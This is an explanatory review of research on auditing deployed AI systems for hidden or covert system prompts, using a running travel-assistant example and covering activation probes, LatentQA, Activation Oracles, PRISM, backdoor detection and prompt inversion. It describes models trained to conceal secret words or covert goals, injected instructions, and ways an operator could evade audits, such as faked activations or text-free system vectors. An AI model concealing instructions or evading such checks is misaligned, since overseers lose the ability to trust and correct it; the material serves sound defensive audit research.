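*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found that prompts can change a trait without moving the activations much in the trait's direction. The researchers gave several models personas such as "cynical" and compared the rated empathy of the replies with the activations during generation. The "cynical" persona changed the rating by as much as 0.74, but no persona moved the activations along the empathy direction by more than 0.055. The gap means little by itself because the two numbers are on different scales,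 but adding the empathy vector directly provides a better comparison. In Llama and Mistral, this moved both the rating and the activations, which shows that the measurement could detect a change in empathy, although it missed most of the change the personas caused. In Qwen, the activations responded only weakly even to the added vector.

An auditor therefore shouldn't clear a system just because its persona scores look normal. None of the usual traits fits the travel assistant well. The auditor could build a vector for commercial bias from prompts that favour various brands and prompts that compare them fairly, but they would still have to guess the kind of instruction.

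### A model that recognises a face instead of judging its age

A model can also depart from its declared task without a hidden instruction. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, May 2026) reports this in models that estimate a person's age from a photograph. The models sometimes recognised the person and answered from memory. Gemma 3, for example, gave an age of 50 for a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32. The reply is a number whether the model estimates the age from the photograph or answers from memory, so its form doesn't show which task the model performed.

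The researchers adapted the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues. They took the activations at the last token from the whole first half of the model, instead of one layer, and averaged them separately for people the model could name and people it could not. This gave two vectors, t(known) and t(unknown). For a new photograph with activations t, they compared the distances:

difference = |t − t(unknown)| − |t − t(known)|

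A positive value means the activations are closer to those for people the model recognises. The researchers flagged a photograph as a case of the shortcut if its activations were typical of known people and unusual for unknown ones.

They then tested photographs of people the models could not know, including 200 images taken from a video platform after the models' training data ended. They flagged about 18% of these images for Qwen 3.5 and 11% for Gemma 4. In such cases the models were presumably mistaking a stranger for someone famous. Telling the models in the prompt to ignore who the person was, or to focus on appearance, made no significant difference. The researchers therefore steered the activations away from the shortcut:

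t′ = t + 3 × (t(unknown) − t(known))

This reduced the average error by 10.8% across models and datasets. The table shows the results for FG-Net, a set of photographs of people who are not celebrities.

| Model | Photographs flagged | Average error in years | Average error after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.00% | 8.36 | 6.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.58% | 9.03 | 7.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.16% | 8.80 | 7.17 |
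| Gemma 4 | 1.16% | 5.23 | 5.08 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 6.98% | 7.06 | 7.13 |

Imgrund and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many of a model's photographs they flagged and how much steering improved its performance. Gemma 3 improved the most although they flagged none of its photographs, so either the flag misses many cases of the shortcut or steering also helps for some other reason. LLaVA had the most flags but did not improve, and they suspect that it is simply poor at the task.

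The study is still the closest of these experiments to detecting a silent change of task, because the model gives the kind of answer its user expects. But the researchers already suspected what the other task was and had examples of it, so they could check whether an activation was closer to the average for the declared task or the average for the other one. An auditor who knows only the declared task has only the first average.

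### When the change is in the weights

A related method looks for hidden behaviour without any guess about what it is, but it looks in the weights. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model they assume to be clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the suspect misbehaves only in rare circumstances, these prompts are unlikely to include them, so the trained copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences across layers:

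score(x) = Σ |h(copy, x) − h(suspect, x)|, summed over layers

They also used a version based on cosine similarity. To compare models, they calculated how many standard deviations each prompt group's average score was above that of ordinary prompts.

In one test, the researchers trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. With cosine similarity, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above, although neither contained the exact trigger. An auditor reading the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of which topics to investigate. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in DeepSeek 7B, where prompts on the sensitive topics scored only 0.85 standard deviations above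 normal.

The researchers deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the search look easier than it would be in practice. All the suspect models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the researchers tried to train the Harry Potter model to avoid detection, the hidden behaviour became unreliable, but they tested this on only one behaviour.

This method can't find a hidden system prompt, because the prompt isn't in the weights. Recording the suspect's activations with the hidden prompt in place wouldn't help. The line about chain X affects ordinary hotel questions, so the copy would learn its effect too. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the unusual computation also occurs on common inputs.

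Their idea of ranking groups of prompts could still help with the confounders. Suppose the auditor sends the live assistant two sets of hotel questions that are alike except that chain X appears only in the first set's listings. They calculate the average difference from the declared run for each set and subtract:

contrast = Δ(with chain X) − Δ(without chain X)

If Δ is (3, 1, 2) with chain X and (3, 1, 0) without it, the contrast is (0, 0, 2). An extra paragraph about cancellation rules should have a similar effect in both sets, so subtraction should remove most of it, but the effect of "favour chain X" should remain. The auditor could repeat this for every large chain without knowing which one the operator favours. A harmless line about chain X, such as a note that its breakfast prices have changed, would also leave a contrast, so the auditor would still have to check how the difference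 affects the ranking.

### Tests on undisclosed system prompts

The full comparison subtracts the activations under the declared prompt from the observed activations and checks the difference against honest variation. A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no test of this method on an undisclosed system prompt. The closest experiment uses the text of the replies instead of activations.

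In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave Olmo 3 7B a system prompt describing a secret desire to harm the user, with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest because there was no opportunity to act on that desire. The model answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives back too much change. Amram removed every reply that contained suspicious words or that a second check found harmful or unusual.

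Amram then used the base version of the model to calculate how probable each reply was after two different introductions. Introduction A described an assistant with the secret desire and introduction B an ordinary one. For a reply x to question q, the evidence is:

Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

A positive value favours the secret desire. Summed over 30 replies, this score distinguished the model with the secret prompt from the same model without it (AUC 0.94). When asked directly which prompt had produced the replies, the instruction-tuned Olmo model scored 0.36 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, so neither could tell the two apart. The method also separated a secret desire to harm from a secret desire to become the user's closest friend (AUC 0.88).

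The replies were therefore less neutral than they looked, even though the prompt had caused no visible misbehaviour. This also has a drawback for an auditor, since a positive result would show that the prompt differs from the declared one but not that it harms anyone. The auditor also has to write both introductions, so the method can only test a suspicion about chain X that the auditor already has.

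Combining many replies is what makes such weak evidence usable. In another of Amram's tests, the model wrote number sequences under a prompt that said it loved either owls or trains. The AUC for telling the two apart was 0.62 with one sequence and 0.96 with 30. This is close to what simple statistics predict. If the scores from the two prompts follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart, then:

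AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to d = 0.43. Adding up 30 independent scores multiplies d by √30, which raises d to about 2.4 and the AUC to 0.95.

The same arithmetic applies to activation differences. An auditor who can't see the effect of "favour chain X" in one recorded run may see it clearly across 30. But a harmless difference that appears in every run, such as a longer prompt, becomes just as clear.

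A direct test would therefore have to include harmless changes. Researchers could take a declared prompt such as "compare hotels impartially" and write several hundred additions of similar length, half of which are harmless and half of which change the ranking. They would train a probe on some kinds of addition and test it on others, so that it could not succeed by recognising familiar instructions. They would need to report both the share of biased prompts the probe flagged and the share of honest prompts it flagged.

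## Can hidden instructions be read from activations in words?

A probe or a comparison with the declared run can show that the travel assistant's prompt has changed, but not what the new prompt says. An activation-to-text model might reveal that. This is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words, for example as "promote chain X without admitting it".

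Such models can recover hidden instructions in controlled tests. The best result is from PRISM, a system that detected the covert goal in 84.4% of cases. But an ordinary language model that was given only the replies detected it in 55.6% of the same cases, and the researchers had chosen cases in which the covert goal affected the reply.

### How activation-to-text models differ from function vectors

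A language model's layers can process vectors that don't come from words. Researchers can therefore put recorded activations where some of the tokens would be, add a question such as "What is the assistant's goal?", and let the model write an answer.

The first systems of this kind used a copy of the model under study with no extra training. They were unreliable because activations from a middle layer differ from the vectors a model normally receives as input. Later systems train the copy on many activations with known descriptions.

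| | Function vector | Activation-to-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations used | A few heads' outputs at the last token | One token or many, often a whole passage |
| How the auditor identifies the task | Compares the vector with a list of known tasks | Reads the description |
| Causal test | Inject the vector and see whether the model performs the task | None built in |

Reading many tokens helps when the information about a task is spread over a prompt or reply. A written description can also name an instruction the auditor never thought of, which a library of vectors can't. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a fluent description may be wrong, whereas a function vector that makes a clean copy perform a task has passed a causal test.

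### LatentQA and hidden personas

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer open questions about activations. They needed activations whose correct description was already known, so they used prompts to create them:

1. Write an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", and follow it with an ordinary question, such as "What color is the sky?"
2. Run the target model on this text and save its activations at one layer.
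3. Have another language model write questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
4. Train a copy of the target model, called the decoder, to give the correct answer from the activations and the question.

In the version published in 2026, Pan and colleagues used 16,732 examples. Of these, 4,670 gave the model a goal, 3,359 gave it a persona and 8,703 gave it information to use. The activations came from layer 15 of the target model, Llama 3 8B.

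For some examples, the researchers left out the activations at the instruction itself, because the decoder could otherwise have learned to copy the instruction's words from them. The activations at the question about the sky still carry some information about the pirate, because attention heads bring it forward from the earlier text. An auditor who records activations only from the user's message onward depends on the same effect.

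Pan and colleagues then tested the decoder on hidden system prompts that told the assistant to pretend to be a particular person. None of these personas had appeared in the decoder's training data. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 used the decoder's answers to choose the most likely persona. For comparison, GPT-4 also chose a persona based on the written conversation, including the assistant's replies.

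The decoder beat the written conversation by 18.7 percentage points when all 25 personas were scientists, but by only 2.7 points when they also included fictional characters and politicians. In one conversation, the assistant's hints about codebreaking fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. GPT-4 couldn't tell from the text which of them it was, while the decoder gave more specific information about Shannon, the correct answer.

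A persona is easy to detect because it can affect every sentence of a reply. In the test, the decoder was also told that there was a persona to find. If an auditor asks "Which hotel chain does the assistant favour?", the decoder may name one even when the assistant favours none. Barez and colleagues list generalisation as an open challenge for LatentQA because a decoder may misinterpret activations that differ from those in its training.

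### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve generalisation with more varied training data. Their activation-to-text models, which they call oracles, learned from about a million examples:

| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a system prompt, using the LatentQA data | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
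| Classify a text | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? |
| Predict nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before these? |

More examples of the third task are easy to make because the text itself contains the correct answer. Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took about 10 hours on one processor. The researchers also trained oracles for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

In the open models, the oracle adds each recorded activation v to its own activation h at a placeholder token:

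h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Rescaling keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the oracle adds (0, 5) to h and gets (3, 9). Without rescaling, activations from different layers could have very different effects just because some are longer.

None of the main tests measured how well an oracle recovers an ordinary system prompt. The closest one used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to follow encoded instructions in its prompt and keep them secret. When asked what the hidden instruction was, the oracle was correct 59% of the time. The best earlier method for reading activations, based on vocabulary projection, reached 52%. Karvonen and colleagues had tried two wordings of the question on separate data and kept the better one.

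The oracles could also describe differences between activations, although they had never been trained on such differences. The researchers gave an original model and a fine-tuned version the same harmless request for a joke, then subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned version's. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions of the difference could typically name the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, but not tell that anything was wrong with it.

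This suggests a way to put the difference between the travel assistant's observed and declared runs into words. If the oracle describes only what changed, the auditor doesn't have to pick the hidden line out of a description of the whole prompt. However, Karvonen and colleagues compared two models rather than two prompts in one model.

### PRISM writes a list of instructions

Real system prompts usually contain several instructions. An oracle that describes the travel assistant's task as "comparing hotels" is correct but misses chain X. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore trained a model to list every instruction it can recover. It works in four steps:

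1. The target model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes a reply to a prompt.
2. The researchers save its residual stream at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of the reply. They save nothing from the prompt's tokens.
3. A trained matrix converts each of these activations into a vector like those the model uses for input tokens.
4. A second copy of Qwen3.5-9B, with a small set of added weights, reads the 128 vectors and writes a bulleted list of instructions.

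PRISM receives no question, so the auditor can't bias the answer by asking about a particular hotel chain.

The training data consisted of about 280,000 ordinary requests, many with several constraints on the reply. None contained a hidden goal or an injected instruction. Qwen3.5-9B extracted the list of instructions from each prompt. In a human check of 180 items, 176 were fully correct.

In the first of two training stages, PRISM learned by supervision to reproduce the correct list token by token. This objective is crude because it penalises good paraphrases and doesn't distinguish a missing instruction from an invented one.

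The second stage used reinforcement learning. PRISM wrote six lists from the same activations, and another language model, the judge, compared each with the correct list. Training then made the better lists more likely. If I is the correct list and Î is PRISM's list, the two main scores are:

coverage = (1/|I|) × Σ μ(s, Î), summed over the instructions s in I

hallucination = (1/|Î|) × Σ (1 − μ(ŝ, I)), summed over the items ŝ in Î

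Here |I| and |Î| are the numbers of items in the two lists, and μ(s, A) is 1 if some item in list A means the same as s, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is therefore the share of real instructions that PRISM found, and hallucination is the share of its own items that have no match. The reward combines them:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

The length penalty applies only if PRISM's list is less than half or more than 1.5 times as long as the correct list. Gressel and colleagues gave coverage more weight because an auditor can check an invented instruction but has no way to notice a missing one.

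Suppose the travel assistant's prompt contains four instructions: compare the hotels, give prices, favour chain X, and do not say so. PRISM outputs "compare the hotels", "give prices" and "answer in French". Its coverage is 2/4, its hallucination is 1/3 and there is no length penalty, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.4/3, or about 0.37. The list gets this middling score even though it misses both covert instructions, which are what the auditor wanted to find. The researchers therefore also measured how often PRISM recovered covert instructions.

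### How often PRISM found the covert instruction

Gressel and colleagues wrote 250 prompts that gave the assistant a harmless role, a covert goal and orders to conceal that goal. They wrote another 250 in which a document, email or other source contained an injected instruction. They also retrained LatentQA and an Activation Oracle on Qwen3.5-9B for a fairer comparison.

| System | Covert goals found | Injected instructions found |
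|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading only the reply | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| LatentQA, retrained | 36.8% | 34.4% |
| Activation Oracle, retrained | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| PRISM, supervised training only | 82.4% | 52.0% |
| PRISM, both stages | 84.4% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.5, which was given no activations, did better than both older activation-to-text systems. The older systems mostly wrote a short summary of the main task, so their low scores don't prove that the activations lacked the information. Reinforcement learning helped a lot with injected instructions but hardly at all with covert goals, where supervised training on lists had already produced most of the gain.

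In one published example, similar to the travel assistant, a note hidden in a meeting transcript instructed the model to present HubSpot, a brand of business software, as objectively superior. PRISM recovered this instruction along with the user's request, while the older systems described only the request.

The researchers kept only prompts for which Qwen3.5-9B followed the covert or injected instruction, which made the test easier. An operator's instruction that changes only one hotel ranking in ten would often leave much weaker evidence.

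They also tried PRISM on DeceptionBench, a public set of prompts that encourage deception. The model complied with only 9 of 300, yet PRISM recovered 87.1% of the covert instructions. PRISM can therefore find an instruction that the model doesn't carry out. But the model sometimes names what it is refusing to do, and this comparison had no text-only system to show how much could be recovered from the refusals alone.

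The scoring was lenient about details that would matter to the travel assistant's auditor. The judge gave half credit for an item such as "promote a product" that didn't name the product. A wrong name didn't count as a hallucination if the real prompt contained an instruction of the same kind. PRISM could therefore report "favour chain Y" when the real instruction was to favour chain X without raising its hallucination rate, which was 0.8% on these prompts.

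PRISM had been trained using the same judge's ratings, so Gressel and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rescore the lists. Across all 1,000 test prompts, half of which had no hidden or injected instruction, PRISM's coverage fell from 76.7% to 73.5% and its hallucination rate rose from 2.0% to 5.1%. It still did better than the retrained Activation Oracle.

Results also depended on which tokens and layers the researchers recorded. Coverage was 52.8% with the last 16 tokens of the reply and 76.7% with the last 128. Layer 16 was the best of the nine they tested. In the prompts with covert goals, PRISM recovered 64.6% of the instructions in Qwen3.5-9B. Versions for two other models recovered fewer, with 58.8% in Gemma 2 9B and 37.1% in Ministral 3 8B. These figures include the harmless instructions as well as the covert ones.

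The main test prompts were about 1,000 tokens long and contained roughly five to seven instructions. Commercial system prompts may be much longer, and the researchers warn that performance can drop when the relevant instructions are spread out or far from the recorded tokens.

### Does PRISM read the prompt or the reply?

The activations at a reply's tokens can reflect the prompt in two ways. The reply's own words may reveal what the prompt asked for, and attention heads bring information directly from the prompt as the model processes each word. Only the second gives an auditor information that isn't in a transcript.

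To separate the two, Gressel and colleagues kept each reply unchanged and recorded its activations again, this time preventing the reply's tokens from attending to the prompt. In another test, they replaced the user's prompt with neutral text. The table gives coverage of all instructions, whether covert or not:

| Condition | Ordinary requests | Prompts with covert goals | All test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
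| Normal | 0.977 | 0.646 | 0.767 |
| Attention to the prompt blocked | 0.930 | 0.328 | 0.538 |
| User's prompt replaced | 0.834 | 0.227 | 0.443 |

Blocking attention made little difference on ordinary requests, because the answer usually makes the request obvious. On prompts with covert goals, it cut PRISM's coverage by about half. GPT-5.5, reading only the reply, scored 0.461 on those prompts, which is below PRISM's normal score but above its score with attention blocked. PRISM's advantage over GPT-5.5 therefore seems to come from information that attention carries over from the prompt.

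The size of that contribution is uncertain. PRISM was not trained on activations recorded under these conditions, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. Gressel and colleagues treat the two experiments as tests of robustness, not as an exact split between the contributions of the prompt and the reply.

### A recovered instruction may have had no effect

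Attention can carry an instruction to the reply's tokens even if the model then ignores it. Training rewarded PRISM for listing ignored instructions too, because the correct lists came from the prompts, before the target model had replied. In the refusals on DeceptionBench, for example, PRISM recovered most of the covert instructions, although the target model had hardly ever followed them.

If PRISM lists "favour chain X" for the travel assistant, the auditor has evidence that this instruction was in the input. A later instruction might have cancelled it, or it might have come from a hotel's web page and been ignored by the assistant. Gressel and colleagues propose labelling each instruction by whether the model followed, refused or ignored it, so that future systems can learn to distinguish these cases.

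In the meantime, the auditor can add the recovered line to the declared prompt in a clean copy of the model and repeat the test with swapped chain names. If the line moves chain X up, it can cause the bias. If the live assistant shows a similar bias, the explanation becomes much stronger.

### Descriptions can come from the describing model's own knowledge

An activation-to-text model is a language model with knowledge of its own, so it may give a plausible answer without using the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate these systems, such as which currency a country uses. With LatentQA's method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from activations. The same model scored 64% when it received the original text and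 no activations, so a high score on these questions isn't evidence of reading another model's internal state.

They then fine-tuned a target model on biographies of fictional people and tried to recover the facts from its activations. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes associated with the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in the third, both the names and the facts were made up. These are the results for LatentQA's method on one question, the person's country:

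| Fictional biographies | Correct country |
|---|---|
| Facts fit the names | 72% |
| Facts shuffled | 3% |
| Names and facts made up | 0% |

The describing model was evidently guessing the country from the name. In another test, the researchers trained the describing model, instead of the target model, on the made-up facts. The describing model gave these facts as answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, even though the target model's activations could not have contained them.

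An auditor could be misled in the same way. "Be polite" and "give accurate prices" are safe guesses about any travel assistant, and if chain X is a famous brand, its name might be a reasonable guess too. As a control, the auditor can run the activation-to-text model on a clean copy of the assistant under the declared prompt. If an instruction appears just as often for the clean copy, it is not evidence of a hidden change.

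Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations. On most of their questions, answering from this reconstructed text worked about as well as LatentQA's method. This is a problem for researchers who want to know what a model has added to its input. It matters less to an auditor looking for a hidden prompt, who wants the text itself. Recovering that text does raise privacy questions.

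These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly asked about facts, not instructions. Karvonen and colleagues later built their own set of fictional biographies and got better results with broader training. In open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained model to about 14% with an Activation Oracle. It reached 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles' answers reflected some information from the activations, but most were wrong.

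### How sure is an oracle of its answer?

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a usable measure of confidence in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They tested four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on target models trained to hint at one of 20 secret words without saying it.

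They compared several measures on 6,000 samples per oracle. The table gives the range across the four oracles for three of these measures. AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Share of 20 repeated answers that agree | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
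| Probability of each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence that the oracles stated was useless. One oracle gave "100" almost every time. Another gave 100% confidence for both a correct and a wrong answer about the word "blue", although its repeated answers agreed with the correct one 75% of the time and with the wrong one only 10% of the time. So an auditor can learn something from how often an oracle's answers agree when it is asked the same question 20 times, but not from the confidence it states.

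Scoring a list of possible words worked best because most of the oracle's wrong written answers weren't on the list. They were words such as "secret" or "password", which often came from the question. When the researchers allowed only the 20 candidates, the oracle gave the correct word in a third to a half of these cases, so the activations evidently contained more information than its written answers did.

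But a list brings back the closed-set problem. An auditor who lists only hotel chains would miss an instruction to favour hotels that pay commission. Asking the oracle repeatedly avoids this problem but measures only consistency, because an oracle that guesses "be polite" from its own knowledge may give the same guess 20 times.

Agreement is also harder to measure for instructions than for single words, because someone has to decide whether "promote chain X" and "be positive about chain X" count as the same answer. Torrielli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jakkli and colleagues, which found that about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

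The choice of layer to record can matter even more than the choice of confidence measure. The oracle that Torrielli and colleagues trained on Qwen3.6-27B was 6% accurate with activations from halfway through the model and 41% accurate with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

### Training on the audited system can create a blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles gave worse results when trained on activations from the system under audit. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of the original model and of the fine-tuned copies.

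| The oracle was trained on activations from | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for copies that gave hints and had been fine-tuned only on the word game. On copies trained to refuse to give hints, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another. Even on these copies, an oracle trained on a copy hiding the same word had no reliable advantage.

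Bersia and Gaintseva could detect the hidden word inside the oracle with a probe even when the oracle didn't write it, so the oracle failed at turning the information into an answer. One plausible reason is that traces of the word were present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, and it learned to ignore them.

The line about chain X would be just as constant in recordings from the travel assistant, so an oracle trained on them might learn to leave out the one instruction the auditor is looking for. Bersia and Gaintseva studied words trained into a model's weights, and it is unclear whether a hidden prompt has the same effect. The auditor can avoid the risk by training the oracle on a clean copy with many different prompts. The auditor can then plant known instructions in that copy, such as "favour chain Y" or "favour hotels that pay commission", and count how many the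 oracle reports before relying on it to read the live system.

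## What would an audit of a deployed system need?

The researchers who tested function vectors, PRISM and Activation Oracles recorded the activations themselves, from models they controlled. An auditor of the travel assistant would have to get them from an operator with a possible motive to hide something. To trust a reading of those activations, the auditor would need:

- activations from the tokens and layers where the task is likely to appear
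- evidence that they come from the system that customers actually use
- a complete declared baseline, with the model version, the prompt and anything the software adds to it, such as the date, hotel listings and past bookings
- a trial of the reading method on the same model, with both planted instructions and harmless changes

The second condition is hard to meet because the operator could run a clean copy of the model on the declared prompt and hand over the resulting activations.

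### Checking that the activations are genuine

An auditor could check the activations against the replies, because the last layer's activation at each token determines the probabilities of the next token. The auditor could send 100 hotel questions through the public website, like any customer, and then ask the operator for all the activations from those conversations.

Suppose the activations imply a 0.3 probability that chain X comes first in each reply, but it comes first in 60 of the 100 replies. The expected number is 30, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Sixty is more than six standard deviations above the expected number, so the activations do not account for the replies.

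The operator could pass this check only by supplying activations that predict the biased rankings, and the auditor could then see the bias in them. The check would also expose a rule that adjusts token scores after the last layer, which the auditor could not detect from activations alone. The auditor would need to know how the software picks tokens, because its settings can make the choices more or less random. They should first try the check on a system with a known bias.

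Someone could also tamper with the recording software. In an October 2026 post on AI systems that cover up misbehaviour, the evaluation organisation METR argued for treating tools that record a system's activity as security-critical infrastructure. The same precaution makes sense when an operator might alter the records.

### Who might have activations but no trustworthy prompt?

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could carry out such an audit. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give these evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its first arrangement in October, which Reuters described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

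| Company | Evaluator | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months | Whether models undermine their developers' control |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Researchers who analyse model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
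| OpenAI | METR | Agreed access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Misaligned behaviour and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, not on the prompts of deployed products. Goodfire's work is closest to reading activations, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

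Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data. If that data includes the prompts that businesses write for products built on Anthropic's models, METR could know a great deal about the model behind the travel assistant but be unable to read the assistant's prompt. The restriction presumably also covers activations from customers' conversations.

Critics say that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. An operator could cite any of these grounds to refuse to supply activations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be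 enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Evaluators have some freedom to report such limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, although it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. An auditor who could not get activations from the live system would need that right to tell readers why the audit could not answer the question.

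A second possibility is a company that hosts another firm's application. Its computers process the prompt's tokens, so it could usually read the text, but its contract might forbid this. In a shared pipeline, where different companies run different layers of one model, a company in the middle would receive only activations.

In a third case, the operator or the law bars the auditor from reading a confidential prompt. Giving the auditor the activations instead could still reveal the prompt, because they can contain enough information to reconstruct it word for word.

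### Recovering the exact prompt from activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token of a standard language model. Some settings of the weights do give two prompts the same activation, but a model that starts from random weights and trains in the usual way has zero probability of ending up with one of them. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of real prompts and found no two with the same activation.

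They then developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt one token at a time. It needs the model's weights and the activation at every prompt token from one layer. Since each activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, the algorithm can work from left to right:

1. Run the model on candidates for the first token until one gives the recorded activation.
2. Keep that token, and try candidates for the second token after it.
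3. Repeat until the end of the prompt.

Suppose a model knows only three words and its activations are single numbers. The recorded activations are 0.9 and 0.4.

| Candidate | Activation as the first word | Activation after "favour" |
|---|---|---|
| favour | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| compare | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| hotels | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first word must be "favour" and the second "hotels". A real model has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so SIPIT decides which candidates to try first using gradients, which show how changes to the input would affect the activation.

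In GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. In a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, SIPIT recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, taking about nine minutes per prompt. At that rate, a system prompt of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, which is short enough for an audit. But this is an extrapolation, since the longest prompts in the timing tests had 200 tokens.

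SIPIT tolerates some noise in the recordings. The error at each token must be less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates. If these are 0.6 apart, the error must stay below 0.3. An operator who heavily rounded the stored activations might therefore prevent recovery. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, a 2026 follow-up, studies recovery from last-layer activations and identifies efficient computation as the main difficulty.

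An auditor with the weights and the prompt-token activations can therefore read the operator's exact instructions, such as "favour chain X and do not say so", and doesn't need a task vector. If the operator has already supplied a prompt, checking it is even easier because the auditor can run the model on it and compare the activations without searching. This works even with only the last token's activation, provided the auditor also has the rest of the input.

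Recovering an unknown prompt from the last token's activations alone should be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Function vectors and activation-to-text models are therefore most useful when the recordings start after the system prompt, or when something other than text has changed the task.

### A system prompt with no text

*You Can't Steal Nothing*, a 2025 paper on protecting confidential prompts, proposes replacing the text of a system prompt with a "system vector" that the operator adds to the model's activations at one layer. The text is then not in the model's context, so users cannot get the model to repeat it. The paper reports that the method preserves the model's abilities and improves how well it follows instructions.

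To train the vector, the researchers collect two replies to each user question q. One reply, y⁺, comes from the model with the written system prompt, and the other, y⁻, comes from the model without it. They then measure how much a vector v changes the log probability of each reply:

gain(y) = log P(y | q, v) − log P(y | q)

Training adjusts the vector to have a high gain for y⁺ and a low gain for y⁻. For example, if the vector raises the probability of y⁺ from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of y⁻ from 0.5 to 0.25, the gains are about 1.39 and −0.69. The vector then makes the model behave more as if it had read the prompt.

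System vectors also take little space to store. One with 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so an operator could keep a different one for every group of customers.

The operator of the travel assistant could train such a vector on a prompt that favours chain X. A complete and accurate text log would then contain only the customers' messages. Input recovery could also mislead the auditor. SIPIT would recover only the harmless text if it used activations from a layer before the injection. If it used a later layer, it might find no matching token, which would at least alert the auditor that something was wrong. But if the operator added the vector only while the model wrote its reply, the prompt-token activations would look normal at every layer.

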